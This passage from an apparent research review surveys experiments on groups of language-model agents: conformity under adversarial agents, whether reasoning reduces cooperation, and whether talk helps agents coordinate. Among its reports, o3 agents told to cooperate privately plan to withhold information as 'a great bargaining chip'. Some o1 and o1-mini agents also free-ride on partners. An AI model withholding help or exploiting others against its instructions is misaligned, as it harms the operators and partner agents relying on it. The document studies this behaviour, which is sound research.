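In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) ran a similar test and found that the average recovered. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly chose whether to escalate the same security alert to a person or dismiss it. Each round had 12 encounters between random pairs. Agents gained 100 points for matching and lost 50 for differing, and each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters. After 15 ordinary rounds, the experimenters swapped up to six agents for adversaries that always chose to dismiss. They later replaced the adversaries, removed them, or turned them back into ordinary agents.

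In the main scenario the evidence was borderline, and ordinary groups dismissed the alert about 53 per cent of the time. With six adversaries, the other six agents dismissed it about 69 per cent of the time. The table below shows what happened after the pressure ended, with four runs for each method.

| What happened to the adversaries | Average dismissal rate at the end | Runs within 5 points of their own old level |
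|---|---|---|
| New agents replaced them | 52.2% | 4 of 4 |
| They became ordinary agents | 54.6% | 3 of 4 |
| They left, and six agents remained | 53.5% | 1 of 4 |

The averages recovered better than the individual runs did. When Magistrali and Shani repeated the replacement test with eight runs, only four ended close to their own old level, and the average never stayed near its old level for five rounds in a row. In all four runs where the adversaries left without being replaced, at least five of the six remaining agents later dismissed the alert again for three or more rounds in a row. Such spells can occur without a second stable state, since a group of six fluctuates a lot and some groups that never contained an adversary had them too.

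Longer pressure did not make the shift more durable. The average returned to 52.9 per cent after 5 rounds of pressure and to 53.1 per cent after 30. The shift was much larger in a second scenario, where the evidence for dismissal was slightly weaker. Ordinary groups dismissed that alert about a quarter of the time, and the adversaries raised the rate among the other agents to nearly 60 per cent. The rate fell back to 25 per cent after short pressure and 23 per cent after long pressure.

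The second scenario is more convincing. In the first, the average moved by only about 16 points, so it might have returned even if another stable state had existed further away.

### One stable state or two

Magistrali and Shani explain the recovery with a model that has a single stable state. From the ordinary rounds, they measured how often an agent dismissed the alert when its memory held 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 dismissals by partners. In the second scenario the rates were 21, 22, 27, 35, 49 and 66 per cent. If *g*(*d*) is the rate after *d* dismissals and the group dismisses at rate *x*, the next rate should be

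F(*x*) = Σ C(5, *d*) *x*^*d* (1 − *x*)^(5−*d*) *g*(*d*),

where the sum runs over *d* from 0 to 5 and C(5, *d*) is the number of ways to choose *d* of the five remembered encounters. This adds up the six rates, each weighted by the chance of having that many dismissals in memory.

Suppose that everyone in the second scenario has been dismissing the alert. Once the adversaries are gone, each agent dismisses it 66 per cent of the time. When the agents' memories have filled with these new choices, the rate falls to 41 per cent, and as the memories keep refilling it falls to 29, 26 and then 25. The group returns because the agents are influenced by their partners' past choices but dismiss the alert less often than those partners did.

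In general, if the slope of the response curve is below 1 everywhere, any difference between two starting points shrinks and there is one stable state. If the slope is above 1 somewhere, there can be two stable states, although a strong enough bias may still leave only one. This happens in the worked example above with β = 2 and *h* = 0.3, where the steepest slope is 2 but the group always returns.

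For the main scenario, Magistrali and Shani calculated that the slope could not exceed 0.904. This is only slightly below 1, and the uncertainty interval runs from 0.78 to 1.02. The limit comes from the largest jump between neighbouring rates, from four dismissals to five, and agents had rarely seen five in ordinary rounds. Near the group's usual behaviour the slope was much lower, at about 0.47, so the evidence that the group recovers from moderate pressure is stronger than the evidence that no second state exists anywhere.

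The steepness also depends on the model's temperature, which was 0.7 in the experiments. Recalculating the limit gives 1.03 for a temperature of 0.5 and 1.19 for 0.2, the temperature De Marzo and colleagues used. A limit above 1 removes the guarantee that there is only one state, but it does not prove that a second exists.

The two studies differed in several other ways:

| | De Marzo and colleagues | Magistrali and Shani |
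|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 50 | 12, or fewer while adversaries were present |
| Models | Nine | One, Llama 3.1 8B |
| What an agent sees | Current positions of all the others | Its own last five encounters |
| Reward for matching | None | 100 points, with 50 lost for differing |
| Question | Two positions without further context | One alert with evidence |
| Usual state | Near agreement, if conformity is strong | Mixed, with 53% dismissing in the main scenario |

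Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B, and their results agree. De Marzo and colleagues also found that groups of this model conformed weakly and returned to their favoured side on the gender question, while groups of Gemma 3 27B stayed trapped. Magistrali and Shani screened four other models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, but when tested alone, these gave almost the same answer to each alert every time. There was no gradual response to measure, so they made no forecast for groups of those models. Their result therefore shows that some groups recover, but there is no evidence yet that most do.

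The reward for matching makes the recovery more surprising. An agent that only wanted points would dismiss the alert whenever it expected more than half of its partners to do so. Its response curve would jump from 0 to 1 at one half, and both full escalation and full dismissal would be equilibria. The actual agents changed their responses much more gradually. If each agent independently dismisses 53 per cent of the time, two partners match only about half the time and earn an average of about 25 points per encounter, compared with 100 under full agreement. The group therefore returned to a state that scored poorly under the rules of the game and was not an equilibrium. The agents recovered partly because they paid little attention to the reward, and a population that followed it more closely could be harder to bring back.

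### Other tests of recovery

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, also found that a belief outlasted the pressure that produced it. They put 30 copies of Qwen2.5-3B on a network and gave them a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. They gradually increased the share of permanent believers, then reduced it to zero. Once the whole group believed the forecast, it kept believing it. The gap in belief between the increasing and decreasing phases was largest for the least plausible temperatures, which took the most pressure to establish. Mistral 7B behaved similarly.

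The design of that experiment made beliefs more likely to persist. Banerjee and Moghaddas told each agent that it tended to accept what enough trusted peers accepted. Their prompt for undecided agents listed the peers who accepted the forecast and described the rest as not having weighed in, so nobody argued against it. They asked agents that already believed the forecast a different question, whether to maintain or abandon the belief, and measured a separate response curve for them. An agent may have kept the belief because of its peers or because the prompt said it already held it. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, only the peers could have this effect.

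*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger lasting effect when the pressure went on longer. A group of 200 agents with profiles based on Reddit users discussed abortion for 50 rounds, and 80 added agents argued for the minority side. When the added agents left after 10 rounds, their side ended about 1 percentage point higher than it did without them. When they left after 30 rounds, it ended 5.5 points higher. Both effects are small, and the comparison is uneven because the group had 40 rounds to recover in the first case and only 20 in the second. Magistrali and Shani gave both of their groups 30 rounds to recover and found hardly any difference in the main scenario.

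A group with more than one stable state can still return to its original state after a brief disturbance. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) let ten agents agree on a name in a naming game and then put a conflicting encounter into their histories. When that encounter was the most recent one, the group lost its convention in all 18 runs with Qwen2.5-14B and all 18 with Qwen2.5-32B. Every run later returned to the old name, although the group could have agreed on any of the others. The disturbance was evidently too short to move the group to another stable state.

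The same study shows that a convention can also break down without outside pressure. Groups of Qwen2.5-14B reached agreement in all 72 runs with memory and varied partners, but they lost it at least once in every run, and only 31 runs ended in agreement. Groups of Qwen2.5-32B lost it in three runs. The smaller model gave much more weight to its latest encounter, even when earlier ones favored a different choice. This tendency may explain part of the difference, but the groups in the disturbance test recovered despite having it too.

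Groups of newer models can instead keep whatever average they start with. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) had groups rate claims from 0 to 100. On debatable topics such as remote work, groups of all four models tested finished with averages close to their starting ones. Such a group has no particular average to return to, so if temporary pressure shifted its average, the shift would probably remain after the pressure ended.

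When a question had a known answer, some groups moved back to it. In one test, Yang started groups far from the true percentage of the Earth's surface that is water, which is 71. Groups of Qwen 3.7 Max moved to about 71 from starting points of both 15 and 90, and groups of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly always did the same. Groups of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed near their starting average, although a single copy asked alone gave about 71. The groups that got back to 71 escaped a bad starting point, but this does not show that discussion made the agents more accurate, since each copy could already give the answer alone.

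Yang also measured how far an agent moves when one neighbour's stated number changes. The slopes ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent that moves 15 per cent of the way towards its neighbours still keeps 85 per cent of its own position, so a group that already agrees has no reason to move. The slopes therefore don't show that groups of the five models tested have only one stable state. With five neighbours instead of one, the slope rose to 0.42 for Claude and 0.67 for GPT-5.5. In written discussions among six agents, the groups of DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed divided while those of Claude and GPT-5.5 converged, the opposite of what one would predict from the one-neighbour slopes. Predicting whether a group will recover therefore requires measuring responses with the same prompt, number of peers and kind of messages that the group will use.

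### Leaving by chance

Below De Marzo and colleagues' boundary, a very large group in the disfavoured state stays there practically forever. In a finite group, enough agents may happen to pick the favoured side at about the same time to push the group past the dividing point, as simultaneous mistakes do in the stag hunt. Physicists call a state metastable if it lasts a long time but eventually gives way.

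Den Hollander and Jovanovski (2019), in *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph*, give the average wait for the matching model of a magnet. It grows in proportion to exp(β*N*Δ*V*), where *N* is the size of the group and Δ*V* is the height of the barrier between the disfavoured state and the dividing point. The height comes from

*V*(*m*) = −*m*²/2 − *hm* + [*s* ln *s* + (1 − *s*) ln(1 − *s*)]/β,

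where *s* = (1 + *m*)/2 is the share of agents on the favoured side.

For β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, the barrier is about 0.019 high, and the wait doubles with every 18 additional agents. If a round means one answer per agent, and agents follow De Marzo and colleagues' equation, a group of 50 would take about 145 rounds on average to get from the disfavoured state to an even split. A group of 100 would take roughly 1,000, and a group of 200 nearly 50,000. The bias matters just as much, since with *h* at 0.1 instead of 0.2, even the group of 50 would need tens of thousands of rounds.

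The experiments did not measure these calculated waits. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether groups were still on the disfavoured side at the end of a run. The 2024 study measured waiting times only for groups that started evenly split and had to reach agreement. Magistrali and Shani did not estimate an escape time, and their model has no second state to escape from. For pairs just below the boundary, the wait should be short enough to measure in groups of 20 to 50 agents. Such a test would also show whether copies of one model drift back sooner than the equation predicts, as they might if something in their prompts made many of them switch together.

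## Does stronger reasoning lead agents out of mutual defection?

Agents might reason their way out of mutual defection instead of waiting for chance to end it, but stronger reasoning could help or hurt, depending on the game and on what the agent is trying to achieve. An agent that reasons carefully about maximising its own points will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If the game is repeated, the same reasoning can favour cooperation, provided the agent expects its partner to respond in kind.

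### Thinking before choosing

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had GPT-4o play a one-shot public goods game 100 times under each condition. Each of four players either kept 100 points or put them into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Keeping the points always earns a player 50 more than contributing them, but each player ends with 200 if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

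GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in 33 per cent when it had to write out 15 reasoning steps first. Five or six steps were enough to cause most of the drop. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again also cut its cooperation by more than half.

The prompt contained the rules, a statement that everything else was uncertain, and a request for a choice. It did not include the goal of earning as many points as possible, so neither choice is a mistake. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o began by clarifying its objective and ended by ensuring its self-interest. The extra steps seem to have let it adopt a goal that was not in the prompt.

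Li and Shirado then compared models from four developers, some with built-in reasoning and some without. The table shows how often each model contributed in the same one-shot game.

| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96% | o1: 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23% | R1: 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking: 93% |

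Cooperation fell in all four rows, but most of these comparisons mix reasoning with other differences in training. The Anthropic row best isolates the effect of reasoning because it compares the same model with reasoning switched off and on, and cooperation fell by only 6 points. Reasoning at length can make a model much less cooperative, as it did with GPT-4o, but some models hardly change, and DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without built-in reasoning.

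Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them how long the game would last. Groups of GPT-4o contributed nearly every time. Groups of o1 contributed about 20 per cent of the time at the start and near that level at the end, so they began close to mutual defection and stayed there. A group gains 400 points a round, or 4,000 over the game, if everyone contributes rather than keeping their points. The GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 on average and the o1 groups 740.

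In groups of two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents, the GPT-4o agents started with a cooperation rate of 95 per cent and the o1 agents with 20 per cent. The o1 agents then cooperated more and the GPT-4o agents less, until the group's overall rate fell below 50 per cent. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but the more o1 agents a group had, the less it earned in total.

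### Free-riding where members can punish it

People often sustain cooperation in public goods games by punishing those who contribute little. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models the same option in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Before each round, every agent joined either a group without sanctions or one whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each agent then played the usual public goods game, with 20 tokens to keep or contribute and contributions multiplied by 1.6. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, so in a group of four, four punishment tokens would cancel the 12 that an agent gains by contributing nothing.

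Llama 3.3 70B, which has no built-in reasoning, contributed more than 90 per cent of its tokens and nearly always chose the group with sanctions. OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed about 40 per cent on average. o1-mini was among the least cooperative, contributing 5.4 of its 20 tokens and joining the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time.

Over the rounds, most conventional models grew more cooperative. Unlike people, they used rewards far more than punishment. Among the reasoning models, some contributed less and less, some stayed at a middling level, and some fluctuated. One o1-mini agent cooperated at first, noticed that the others usually gave around 10 tokens, and concluded that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride."

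That conclusion is correct for a single round without punishment, but it leaves out how the other agents will respond once they see the free-riding. In this case, reasoning led an agent away from a partly cooperative state, which is different from failing to get a group out of mutual defection.

### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a task in which an agent, unlike a free-rider, gains nothing by holding back. Ten copies of a model work together for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four of 100 pieces of information, which are initially divided among the agents. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send copies of pieces it holds, and submit finished tasks. All of these actions are free, and a public directory lists who holds what. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and to maximise the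 group's total revenue.

The best policy is to ask for everything that is missing, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 200 in 20 rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204.

If agents cared only about their own revenue, a group in which nobody sends anything would be in a weak equilibrium, because an agent would neither gain nor lose revenue by sending. Agents that follow their instructions always have a reason to send, but one willing sender cannot do much alone because the four pieces for a task are usually held by several agents.

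Groups of OpenAI's o3 finished only 17 per cent as many tasks as the program, which finished 204, while groups of the weaker o3-mini finished 50 per cent as many. To find out whether agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece, so the agents mainly had to reply. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, so the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table gives finished tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

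| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

With automatic replies, o3 did almost as well as possible, so it could ask effectively and submit at the right time. When it mainly had to reply, it reached only 15 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at getting what it needed.

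The agents' private notes also support this. In 39 per cent of o3's notes, the agent planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found no such plans in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.

The results for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini are harder to interpret. Both did much worse with automatic requests than in the normal game, although the extra requests should only have made it easier to help. In the normal game, o3-mini had replied truthfully to 95 per cent of requests. The automatic messages may have changed how these agents behaved, so their low scores may reflect more than unwillingness to help.

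Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies: giving agents explicit steps to follow (request, send, submit); paying them a bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent, a tenth of what a task earned; and hiding other agents' revenues, public messages and the agent's own past notes. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 17 to about 49 per cent of the ceiling, while the explicit steps raised it to about 31 per cent. The steps worked better for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini, which reached about 82 per cent and 77 per cent respectively. Hiding information doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, though only to 12 per cent, and reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15 per cent.

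These results only partly match the diagnosis. The automated versions suggest that GPT-5-mini was unwilling to share, yet it gained more from clear steps than from payment. An operator would therefore have to test a remedy on the model it is meant for. Even when paid, o3 achieved less than half of what was possible, although it had instructions to help and nothing to lose by helping.

### Sharing a limited resource

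Agents that reason alike may have particular trouble when they need to act differently from one another. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), four agents decide each round whether to request one unit of a resource that can serve only two of them. Agents that request it win a point if at most two do so, and agents that stay away win a point if more than two request it. All other agents lose a point. The agents cannot talk to each other.

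If each of the four agents flipped a coin to decide whether to make a request, three or more would make one in 5 of 16 cases, so the system would be overloaded 31 per cent of the time. It was overloaded 54 per cent of the time with smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and 72.5 per cent of the time with larger ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The agents overloaded the system partly because they made too many requests. An overload takes at least three requests, so overloads in 72.5 per cent of rounds mean an average of at least 2.2 requests per round, more than the system can serve. Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents made their requests together because they drew similar conclusions from the same short history, but this cannot fully explain the overloads.

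The payoffs help explain why they kept doing so. When three agents make requests, each loses a point. If one of them had stayed away, it would still have lost a point, although the other two would have fitted within the capacity. None of the three can gain by changing its own choice, so a mild overload is an equilibrium. The agents' stated goal was to collect points, while Mori and Johnson judged them mainly by how often the system overloaded.

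The gap between large and small models is also uncertain because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs differed in other ways. One line of the prompt made a bigger difference than model size. In a version with three agents and room for one, groups of large models overloaded the system in 89 per cent of rounds when the prompt described the agents as optimistic, and in 25 per cent when it described them as cautious.

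An older experiment with a shared resource had a more encouraging result for stronger models. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a fishery, a pasture or a river that can absorb only so much pollution. The fishery starts with 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. Each agent can therefore take 10 tonnes every month without depleting the stock.

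Small errors grow quickly in this game. If one agent takes 11 tonnes in the first month and everybody takes 10 from then on, 49 tonnes are left after the first month's catch, then 48, 46, 42, 34 and 18 in the following months. The last 18 tonnes grow to only 36, so the agents empty the lake in the seventh month. An agent that cannot foresee this has little reason to hold back.

Only the strongest models of the time preserved the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Piatti and colleagues found that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of their actions. The resource lasted longer when agents were made to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. Better reasoning helps here because an agent that overfishes also destroys its own future catch. The agents could also talk between harvests, which Piatti and colleagues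 found mattered a great deal, so the stronger models may have succeeded partly because their discussions were better.

### Fairness and long-run planning

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two agents left a Nash equilibrium. Both were copies of Google's Gemini Pro, and each repeatedly chose a quantity *x* and earned 15*x* minus *x* times the total quantity. In equilibrium both choose 5, because that is the best reply to the other's 5, and each earns 25. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.

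Both agents started at 5. In the second round, one dropped to 4, which lowered its own earnings by 1 point and raised its partner's from 25 to 30. The partner dropped to 4 in the next round, and by the fifth round both had settled on 3.75. The first agent to drop lost little because earnings change little close to a best reply. By contrast, a lone cooperator in the usual prisoner's dilemma loses its entire one-point payoff.

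Yao and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that fairness was central to their cooperation. They modelled each agent as if it added θ times the other's earnings to its own. In this game, leaving aside a further term for unequal choices, an agent that chooses *x* while its partner chooses *y* has

θ = (15 − 2*x* − *y*)/*y*.

θ is 0 for an agent at its best reply. It was 0.4 for the agent that dropped to 4, and 1 for both agents once they were at 3.75, as if each valued the other's earnings as much as its own.

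But this calculation derives θ from the choices it is supposed to explain. An entirely selfish agent would also lower its quantity if it expected its partner to follow. The end of the game fits that explanation better, because one agent raised its quantity in the second-to-last round and played only for itself in the last. An agent that cared about fairness for its own sake would have had no reason to stop holding its quantity down.

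The prompt also mattered a great deal. In one prompt for a related bidding game, Yao and colleagues told the agents that they would all earn more by lowering their bids together, and advised them to signal with a low bid and punish anyone who exploited it. When told only to maximize their earnings in the current round, the agents moved to the Nash equilibrium. When told to maximize their total over many rounds, without further advice, they changed their choices slowly and the result depended on their opening moves. The experiment shows that a model can escape a bad equilibrium once someone has explained how, but not that it can find a way out unaided.

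Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proved a more general result about agents that learn during a repeated game. Such an agent works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of strategies that its opponent might be using and gives each a probability.
2. After every round, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence.
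3. It draws one strategy from the list according to these probabilities and plays the best reply to it.

The proof assumes that the opponent's true strategy is on the list and that the evidence eventually rules out any other strategy that would give the agent a different decision to make. Each agent then learns to predict the course of play accurately, and the random draw in the third step stops mattering. Since every agent is now choosing a nearly best reply to what the others will actually do, their play is close to a Nash equilibrium. Kang proved that this happens with probability 1 in infinitely repeated games, except for a class that the theorem excludes.

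The theorem does not establish which equilibrium the agents will reach, and permanent mutual defection is one of them. If two agents each believe that the other will always defect, both defect, and every round confirms their belief, so learning gives them no reason to change. The "game-theoretic failures" in Kang's title are failures to reach any equilibrium, so by that definition agents that settle on mutual defection have succeeded.

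In Kang's prisoner's dilemma experiments with the open model Qwen 3.5 27B, agents that answered directly were in some equilibrium in every late round, but that measure counts mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Kang then described a specific cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it. Agents that answered directly, or predicted only the next move, never followed the cooperative path in the late rounds. Agents that inferred the opponent's whole strategy and compared the long-run results of their own options followed it 99.5 per cent of the time.

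All the agents had the same prompt, so the difference in their results came from planning ahead. But the prompt had already specified which equilibrium to aim for, and choosing one is often the hardest part of the problem. The agents also had no history of defection to overcome.

### More capable models or different developers

*GT-HARMBENCH*, by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), is the widest comparison of recent models. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a database of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each structured as a simple two-player game. In one prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Each of fifteen models played against itself. The table shows how often selected models reached the jointly best outcome.

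| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between capability and good joint outcomes, and strong models appear at both ends of their table. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro came out in the same month, yet Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and Gemini 3 Pro rarely did. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters did better than GPT-5.2 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The stag hunt results are more worrying for stronger models because the jointly best outcome in that game is also an equilibrium, and a model playing against itself could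 reach it without any sacrifice.

How the scenario presents the payoffs also matters. Cobben and colleagues added explicit payoff numbers to the stories for the prisoner's dilemma and for Chicken, a game in which both sides suffer most if neither gives way. The jointly best outcome became 10.6 percentage points less common on average. Its frequency fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas.

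Bare payoff tables may therefore make agents look more selfish than they would be in a realistic setting. But a story about weapons or medicine may equally prompt a model to give the answer that sounds responsible. An agent that trades or bids for a company will see plenty of numbers, so the results with explicit payoffs are probably the better guide for that kind of work.

Other comparisons do not show a consistent trend with capability either. Among Yadav and colleagues' eight models, the correlation between users' ratings of a model and its output was 0.16, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 both reason at length, yet Gemini finished first and o3 second-last. In Kumar and colleagues' games, models trained to reason did no worse than the rest, although the supposedly stronger reasoner failed in the Phase-Transition game.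 In Affonso's tests, Google's Flash models became far more cooperative from one generation to the next, while OpenAI's small models became far less so.

The differences between developers' models are larger and more consistent than any effect of capability, which suggests that training strongly affects whether models cooperate. Developers decide which answers to reward, and those rewards may influence whether a model treats an unexplained game as a contest for points or as a joint task. None of these studies varied the training, so they cannot show which part of it matters. They do show that extra reasoning often pushes a model further towards whatever goal it has assumed. It pushed GPT-4o further towards raising its own score, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet went on cooperating.

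Most of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Among the newer models that Huynh and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Luna responded best to incentives, but it earned only slightly more than Claude Haiku 4.5, which contributed its share by default.

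## Does letting agents talk get them out?

Agents that cannot reason their way out of a bad equilibrium may still escape it by talking to one another. This works best when they all want the same outcome and only doubt that the others will do their part. In one experiment, a single word from each agent was enough to get four agents to hunt stag together. The results are mixed when agents gain by breaking their promises. In most of these experiments the agents could talk from the start, but in one, agents already in open conflict negotiated a truce.

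### Why an empty promise can be worth believing

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it neither changes the payoffs nor binds anyone. Cheap talk can therefore only work by changing what the players expect of each other.

In the two-player stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, a hunter needs to be more than two thirds sure of the other. Suppose half of all speakers plan to hunt stag and always say so, while a share ℓ of those who plan to hunt hare also say "stag". The probability that a speaker who says "stag" means it is then

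0.5/(0.5 + 0.5ℓ) = 1/(1 + ℓ).

If fewer than half of the hare hunters lie (ℓ < 1/2), this is above 2/3 and the listener should hunt stag. If they all lie, the promise carries no information, and the odds that the speaker will hunt stag stay even. A speaker who expects to be believed also has a reason to keep the promise, because when the listener hunts stag, hunting stag earns the speaker 4 and hunting hare earns 3.

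In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, promising to cooperate doesn't change the incentive to defect, even if the players believe each other, because each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Talk might still work on agents that care about keeping their word as well as earning points. In a repeated dilemma where cooperation is also an equilibrium, talk can help the players settle on it.

### One word among four hunters

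*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* tested cheap talk in a four-agent stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each earns 10 points. Otherwise, those who hunted stag earn nothing. An agent that hunts hare always earns 3, so it gains nothing by luring others into a stag hunt it plans to skip. Hunting stag is worthwhile if the chance that all three others will join is above 30 per cent. If they choose independently, an agent must be about 67 per cent sure of each.

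The groups played three rounds. In the version with messages, each of the four agents broadcast one word before each round, and all of them saw the four words before choosing.

| Group | Stag rate without messages | Stag rate with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs of models from the same family | 52.2% | 100% |

The first row covers groups of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without messages, the same-family groups did better than these mixed groups, perhaps because similar models make similar choices. But their agents still averaged only 17.9 points over the three rounds, compared with 30, the maximum, when they could talk. If every agent had hunted hare whenever the stag hunt failed, the average would have been about 20, so some agents must have hunted stag in those rounds.

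The agents could send any word. Some tried "together", "cooperate" or "hunt", but they quickly converged on "stag", which made up 73 per cent of the messages in cooperative rounds. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* attributes the word's success to its naming an action. "Hunt" could refer to either animal, and "together" leaves the listener to work out what the speaker will do. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because the agents chose their own words.

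The instructions may have contributed to the effect. Before sending its word, each agent read that the message should help it coordinate with the others. Agents in the silent version did not get this hint. The experimenters could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the messages by having agents write a word that nobody sees. They could also test whether talking gets agents out of a bad equilibrium by having a mixed group play hare for several silent rounds before letting its members send messages.

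### When contributing has a price

The same study added one-word messages to a public goods game with punishment. Four agents received 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and each token an agent spent on punishment took three from the agent being punished.

| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution rate | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
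| 4 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the usual multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions but made the agents poorer. Each agent would have earned 200 tokens if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. If the contribution rate is the share of tokens paid in, each agent would have earned about 285 tokens at the 71 per cent rate without punishment, so punishment destroyed more than half of those earnings. In the silent groups, punishment destroyed about 73 tokens per agent. The study's explanation is that agents who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment.

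With four agents and a multiplier of 4, each token contributed returns exactly one token to the agent that contributed it. An agent therefore loses nothing by contributing, and talk led every agent to cooperate, as one would expect from the theory. But full contributions over ten rounds would have earned each agent 800 tokens, not 480. Either punishment accounts for the difference, or the 100 per cent cooperation rate includes agents that contributed only part of their tokens.

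Text from outside the group can also make cooperation harder. In another part of the study, agents first played a series of shorter games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a lesson for the next prompt, and one of these lessons recommended defecting from the first round. Agents that received the lessons averaged 153.6 tokens in the final public goods game, while agents that had played no earlier games averaged 211.7. Agents that played the same series but received only bland advice averaged 251.1, so it was evidently the lessons that lowered the average, not the earlier games. An operator who passes summaries from one group of agents to another could therefore spread the first group's pessimism about cooperation.

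### When a program reverses the reports

In the stag hunts run by Liu and colleagues, agents announced their choices in turn, each with a one-sentence reason that later agents could read. For some agents, a program reversed the announcement and had the model write a new reason to match. The program also carried out the reversed choice, so an agent that chose stag could end up hunting hare.

When a hunt needed three of five agents, reversing one agent's move did no visible harm. The hunt succeeded 97 per cent of the time, whether one counts the agents' own choices or the moves that the program carried out. With four agents reversed, the hunt would have succeeded 78 per cent of the time on the agents' own choices, but it actually succeeded 12 per cent of the time. Most of that gap follows directly from the reversals, because once the program reverses three agents, only two hunt stag even if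 all five choose to.

The agents probably persisted partly because their prompt told them to help the group coordinate on the best equilibrium. Persisting also lost them points. With four agents reversed, the remaining agent averaged 1.44 points per round, when hunting hare would have guaranteed it 2. The agents did respond to the public moves they read, though, and were about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag when all the earlier moves were stag than when none were.

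This is weak evidence about lying, because the announcements matched what the program then did. No agent announced stag and then hunted hare. Liu and colleagues suggest that future work test false talk by changing the announcements but not the actions.

### Watching without talking

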